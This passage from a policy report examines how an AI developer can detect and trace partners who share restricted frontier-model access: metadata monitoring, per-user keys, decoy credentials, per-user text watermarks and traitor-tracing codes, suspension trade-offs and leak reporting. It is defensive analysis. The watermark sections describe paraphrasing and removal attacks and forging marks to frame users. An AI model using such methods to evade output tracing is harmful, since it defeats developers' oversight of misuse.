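Most of these concerns are about content, but three of the four signals in the table above need only metadata. The least intrusive compromise is therefore for the developer to monitor location, timing and volume itself and leave the conversations with the partner. The developer would need to keep the metadata for longer than a few days. Some partners will object that even metadata reveals when they are working on an incident, but it is far less sensitive than the prompts.

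The developer could also receive a copy of each alert that concerns credentials, showing only a case number, a category and a date. It could then give the partner a deadline to name the person who used the account and that person's employer, much as BIS sets deadlines for overdue checks. The developer would have to trust the answer in most cases, but a partner that gave a false name in writing would take a bigger risk than one that quietly closed a case.

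The developer could ask for more in the most permissive tiers. EFS offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so it seems a partner could hold its own logs and still let Anthropic's reviewers examine flagged conversations. Anthropic's older arrangement also lets a company with zero data retention turn on 30-day retention for just one workspace. A bank could confine Mythos to a single workspace that Anthropic can review and keep its lawyers' work elsewhere. With at most 25 users in Specialized Access, this would expose only a small part of the bank's traffic.

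If even that is too much, an outside auditor with the right clearances could read the flagged conversations and tell the developer only whether the user was someone it had approved. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for disputed cases.

### Blind spots at cloud platforms and other intermediaries

The developer sees less when a partner buys through a cloud platform. On Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the EFS safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores and processes the retained conversations and doesn't share them with the model developers. That is a large change from June, when AWS told customers that Anthropic required human review as well as 30 days' retention.

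The change is good for privacy, but it splits the evidence between companies. Suppose a partner uses Mythos through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, and an engineer has lent out both logins. Amazon may see one unusual signal and Anthropic another. An alert based on both signals might be right 89% of the time, but an alert based on only one would be right 8% of the time, so each company may reasonably ignore the one it has.

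Amazon's own records may be split across regions. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, Bedrock stores the retained data in the region where it processed each request. Amazon also gave zero data retention until 31 December 2026 to customers eligible for EFS, so part of the traffic on its platform has had little monitoring over time.

Anthropic and Amazon could fix much of this without exchanging any conversations. Partners must already prove they control their cloud accounts when they apply, so Anthropic knows which partner each account belongs to. Amazon could report the number and type of credential alerts on each account, and Anthropic could match them with its own alerts.

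Coding tools and other products built on the model are harder to monitor. A tool may send requests for thousands of customers from its own servers. The location signal then shows only where those servers are, and the volume signal combines all the customers' usage. Anthropic lets the makers of such tools create user profiles, which contain information about their end customers but no prompts or answers. If the tool attached the right profile to every request, Anthropic could build a separate baseline for each customer. It would still depend on the tool's maker to keep the profiles accurate, and a profile for a corporate customer wouldn't identify individual engineers.

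A developer can test an intermediary directly. For example, the developer could open an account on the intermediary's platform, have two employees in different countries share the login for a week, and see whether the intermediary detects the sharing and how long it takes to report it.

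## Tracing a leak and withdrawing access

When a developer learns of a leak, whether from its own monitoring or from a journalist, it needs to find the login the outsider is using. If it succeeds, it can cancel that login without affecting anyone else. If it knows only that somebody at one of 200 partners has let an outsider in, it must either let the leak continue or cut off many honest users.

### Separate addresses, keys and decoys

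The easiest way for a developer to trace a leak is to give each partner a separate web address and each engineer and program a separate key. When a key turns up in public code, the developer can look up whose it was. If each address accepts only its own partner's credentials, a partner who guesses another's address still can't use it.

Separate keys are less useful for tracing a leak when a whole team shares one key, or when one testing firm holds logins at many partners and each key points to a different company.

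A decoy credential is a key that looks real but grants no access. The developer gives each partner a different one, and the partner leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a configuration file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single attempt to use it shows that somebody has been reading that partner's files. False alarms should be rare, although a partner's own security scanner might try any key it finds. Decoys help catch intruders who search for credentials, but not an engineer who gives a friend a working login.

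### Marking the model's text

Leaked text can also surface without a key, for example when someone posts an exploit on a forum. A developer that stores its customers' conversations can search them for the same passage. Under zero data retention there are no conversations to search, but the developer can still trace the text if its wording contains a hidden watermark that identifies the account.

A model writes in text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, not the access tokens that programs use to log in. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every option. One common watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves and makes the tokens in one half more likely. Readers don't notice, but the developer can redo the split and count how many tokens came from the favoured half. To record a user's number in binary, the developer favours one half for a 0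 and the other for a 1. Thirteen bits can distinguish 8,192 users, and 24 bits nearly 17 million.

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, encode a 24-bit ID as a longer codeword, so that the developer can still identify the user after misreading some of the bits. The version they recommend recovered the full ID from 99.8% of 200-token texts (roughly 150 words) written by Llama 2 7B. It did worse on some models trained to follow instructions, the kind partners use. On one of these, it recovered 90.6% of IDs from 200 tokens and 61.6% from 127.

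Favouring some tokens can make the writing slightly worse. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by shifting the random number that the model uses to pick each token. The size of the shift encodes part of the ID. The shifted number is just as random as the original, so the token probabilities stay the same. The method recovered a 36-bit ID from 91.7% of 200-token texts, compared with 28.9% for the best earlier method of this kind.

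Rewriting the text does much more damage to the mark. Guo and colleagues tested this with an 18-bit ID and their error repair switched off:

| What the attacker does | Texts that still reveal the full ID |
|---|---|
| Replaces 10% of the tokens | 85% |
| Runs the text through a paraphrasing model | 38% |
| Uses a rewriting attack designed to remove watermarks | 9% to 23%, depending on the attack |

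The method is more accurate on longer texts. At 5,000 tokens, it read more than 98% of individual bits correctly after each of the four rewriting attacks. If errors were independent, 98% accuracy per bit would give a fully correct 18-bit ID only about 70% of the time. A partly correct ID can still shorten the list of suspects.

No developer is publicly known to mark text with a customer's identity. Google marks text from its Gemini app, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) noted that OpenAI had a working prototype for ChatGPT. Both systems were designed to show that a model wrote the text, which is easier than identifying the customer. A developer could be secretly using a watermark keyed to each user, since a good one is invisible.

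Even a perfect watermark can identify only an account, so if someone leaks answers through an engineer's borrowed login, the watermark will point to the engineer. Guo and colleagues describe attacks that learn some watermarks' patterns from many answers and forge them, which could let an outsider frame an honest partner. A developer should therefore treat a watermark as a reason to investigate an account, and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

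### When several users combine their copies

Cohen and colleagues explain traitor tracing with the example of a film distributor that sends copies to reviewers before the premiere. The distributor hides a different codeword in each copy, one letter per scene. A single reviewer who leaks a copy is easy to identify, but several reviewers can splice scenes from their copies into a version that matches none of them. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords that lets the distributor identify at least one of the culprits from the spliced version.

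These codes usually depend on the "marking assumption" that colluders can detect a mark only where their copies differ. The colluders can choose either version there, but they leave in place any mark that all their copies share.

*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example of an early code by Dan Boneh and James Shaw:

| User | Codeword |
|---|---|
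| 1 | 111 111 111 |
| 2 | 000 111 111 |
| 3 | 000 000 111 |
| 4 | 000 000 000 |

Suppose the leaked copy reads 001 011 111. The first block is mostly 0s and the second is mostly 1s, so the distributor accuses user 2, the only user whose first two blocks differ. If the distributor hides the nine digits in a secret order, the other three users can't tell those two blocks apart, and a copy they made together should have about as many 1s in the first block as in the second. Three digits per block are far too few to prove anything, so real codes are much longer. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019).

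The mathematician Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square, and proved that no code can do fundamentally better. For each position, Tardos's method picks a random probability and gives each user a 1 with that probability. After a leak, the distributor compares every user's codeword with the leaked copy and scores the matches, with rarer symbols counting for more. Innocent users average about zero, while at least one colluder should score much higher. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the code length as:

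*L* = 100*c*² ln(*n*/*ε*)

Here *c* is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, *n* is the number of users, *ε* is the acceptable chance of accusing an innocent user, and ln is the natural logarithm. With five colluders, 5,000 users and a 1% chance of a false accusation:

*L* = 100 × 25 × ln(500,000) ≈ 2,500 × 13.1 ≈ 32,800 positions

The constant 100 left a wide safety margin. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about five times shorter could be enough. *The Blob* (2020) quotes a later result that replaces 100 with π²/2, or about 4.9, which shortens the code in the example to roughly 1,620 positions. Guarding against ten colluders instead of five would still take four times as many positions.

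The watermark by Guo and colleagues carried 36 positions in every 200 tokens. At that rate, 1,620 positions would take 9,000 tokens, or nearly 7,000 words. The comparison is rough because that watermark wasn't designed to handle colluders. Cohen and colleagues designed one for that purpose and proved that it identifies at least one colluder without blaming innocent users, provided enough of the model's text survives. The amount of text it needs also grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders.

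Unlike film reviewers, partners who pool their access don't start with copies of the same text. Five engineers would more likely paste together passages from five accounts, each with its own mark. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) studies such mixed documents, where a detector must decide whether each token carries a mark and, if so, whose. For long passages, token-level attribution is probably more practical than a Tardos code.

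### Why a bug report is hard to mark

A watermark needs places where the model could have chosen different words. A bug report has few such places, since it may consist of a file name, a function name and ten lines of code. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out code as particularly difficult to watermark because the next token is often nearly certain.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, worked out how much text a developer needs. For an unedited text and a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact, the minimum is approximately:

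number of tokens = ln(*N*/*δ*) / *h*

*N* is the number of users, *δ* limits the chance of a false accusation, and *h* is the entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. With 5,000 users and *δ* at 1%, the numerator is again about 13.1. The developer therefore needs about 13 tokens if *h* is 1, but about 260 if *h* is 0.05 because the model is writing predictable code. Practical systems need more, especially if they have to work after the text has been edited.

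It also takes more text to identify the user than to detect that a model wrote the text. In one simulation with 4,096 users, Li and colleagues could detect the watermark in 1,400 tokens 99% of the time but identify the right user only 28% of the time. A developer could know that a leaked report came from its model but not know which partner to contact.

More importantly, the valuable part of a bug report is a fact. If the model finds that a program fails to check the length of a password, anyone can remove the watermark by restating that in their own words. Partners that sell managed services have to review findings before passing them on, so honest staff may remove the watermark too.

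Records of which partner found which flaw would be more useful. A partner could log each flaw by product, version and function, and list everyone it told. If the flaw leaked, the developer could ask which partners had recorded it. Even then, several partners may have found the same flaw in the same open-source program, and an outsider may have found it independently.

### How much to switch off

A developer can withdraw access from one user or from everyone.

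| What it suspends | Who loses access | How soon it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A user or key | One engineer or program | Almost at once if the service checks each request against a list of cancelled credentials; otherwise when the access token expires |
| A workspace or project | One team | The same |
| A partner | All its approved users | The same on the developer's own service; on a cloud platform, when the platform acts |
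| The programme | Every partner | Within hours, as in June 2026 |

Suppose suspending an engineer's login for a day does 1 unit of harm, and an outsider using that login for a day does 10. If *p* is the probability that the login has leaked, suspending it for a day prevents 10*p* units of harm on average and causes 1 unit whether or not it has leaked. Suspension is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 10%. The single-signal alert from the monitoring example, which was right 8% of the time, falls just below that threshold, while two independent signals, at 89%, are well above it.

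In this example, suspending all 25 engineers at the partner does more harm (25 a day) than one leaked login can, even if the developer is certain about the leak. But if the outsider might be a ransomware gang that could do 1,000 a day in harm, a 2.5% chance of that would justify suspending the whole team until the developer finds the leaked login. Good tracing is valuable mainly because it makes such broad suspensions shorter and less common.

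The time it takes to notice a leak usually matters more than the time it takes to cancel a login. The Discord group had Mythos Preview for about two weeks. If the group's access had depended on a token that lasted an hour, shortening the token's lifetime to a minute would have reduced the total exposure by about 0.3%.

A broad cut-off can also miss some users. The June order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic left its other models running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. Before a developer withdraws a partner's access, it needs a list of every model version, account and cloud platform the partner can use.

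### What a cut-off can't undo

Cancelling a login doesn't recover copied answers or disable a model trained on them. A contract can require an outsider's employer to delete its copies, but the developer can't check every laptop and backup.

An intruder who took over an administrator's account could also have added a user or a new key as another way in, so the developer should review everything that account changed before reopening the workspace.

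Unpatched flaws are the most urgent problem. The developer should try to list every flaw that the outsider found or could have read about, then warn the makers of the affected software, starting with the most dangerous flaws. It needs the conversations to do this, and they may exist only in the partner's storage. If it suspends the partner's whole cloud account in a hurry, it could lose access to them.

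### When the cut-off is a mistake

A security team that loses its model during an attack may have no time to set up another. Restoring access can also take much longer than deciding to withdraw it. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in June the first "trusted" American firms waited about a fortnight to get Mythos 5 back.

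Attackers could cause a suspension on purpose. Someone who had stolen a partner's key could publish it just before attacking the partner. If the developer automatically suspended the entire organisation, the partner would lose access to the model during the attack. The developer can avoid this by cancelling only the published key and issuing a new one.

Developers can limit the damage from mistaken suspensions by leaving the public model available, agreeing on an emergency contact with each partner in advance, and having a person review every suspension within a few hours. A suspended partner that is under attack could get a temporary login for two named engineers, on devices the developer has already checked. One of the two could still be the leaker, but the risk is far lower than if the developer reopened the account to everyone.

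### Warning others and going to court

If a leak came through a testing firm that serves 20 partners, the other 19 need to know quickly. A useful warning includes the firm's name, the dates and the signs partners should look for in their logs. It doesn't have to name the partner where the leak began, which may have done nothing wrong.

Governments may also expect developers to report a leak. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised to report serious misuse to the US government quickly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though a borrowed login that caused no harm might not count.

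A developer may be able to use computer crime law against a contractor it has no contract with. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of David Nosal, a former recruiter whose associates had used a current employee's password to enter their old firm's database. The employee had willingly lent the password, but the court held that only the company could authorise the access. The ruling is close to Christianson and Harbison's view that B can't extend A's trust to C without A's consent. But lawsuits are slow, and an outsider in another country may ignore them. They are more useful against a reseller with money and a public address than against someone on Discord.

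Developers have reason to warn one another too, since a firm that Anthropic removes could apply to OpenAI the next day. Technical details, such as the addresses and devices a reseller uses, are fairly easy to share. A common blacklist of companies is riskier, because one developer's mistake could shut a firm out of every programme, and an agreement among competitors not to serve somebody can break competition law. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse of AI models, so much of the information sharing depends on private contacts.

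### Why a partner might hide a leak

The partner often finds out about a leak first, and its contract usually requires it to tell the developer. But it may lose access to the model if it does. Suppose a partner that reports a leak loses access for three months, while one that hides a leak and gets caught loses access for two years. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, a partner that hides a leak loses an average of 2.4 months of access, so a partner that cares only about access will keep quiet.

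In general, it pays to report when:

cost of reporting < chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

The developer can reduce the penalty for reporting a leak or increase the expected penalty for hiding one. If it suspends only the affected login for a week, a partner loses less by reporting than by hiding. If better tracing raises the chance of getting caught to 50%, the average loss of access from hiding rises to a year, and reporting is worthwhile even with the three-month suspension. Raising the penalty alone is less effective, because a small partner has little to lose beyond its access.

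US pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A developer could similarly promise that a partner won't lose its place in the programme over an accidental leak that it reports within, say, three days.

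An amnesty like this could make partners careless, since they could avoid penalties by reporting leaks quickly. The developer could limit it to one or two leaks a year and require the partner to fix the cause. The developer would also have to honor the amnesty when a leak is embarrassing, because other partners will notice how it treats the first one to come forward.

Developers are also tempted not to report leaks, because telling the government about one risks bad headlines, lost customers and perhaps another order like the one in June. If officials respond to an honest report by shutting down a whole programme, the next developer will be more reluctant to come forward.
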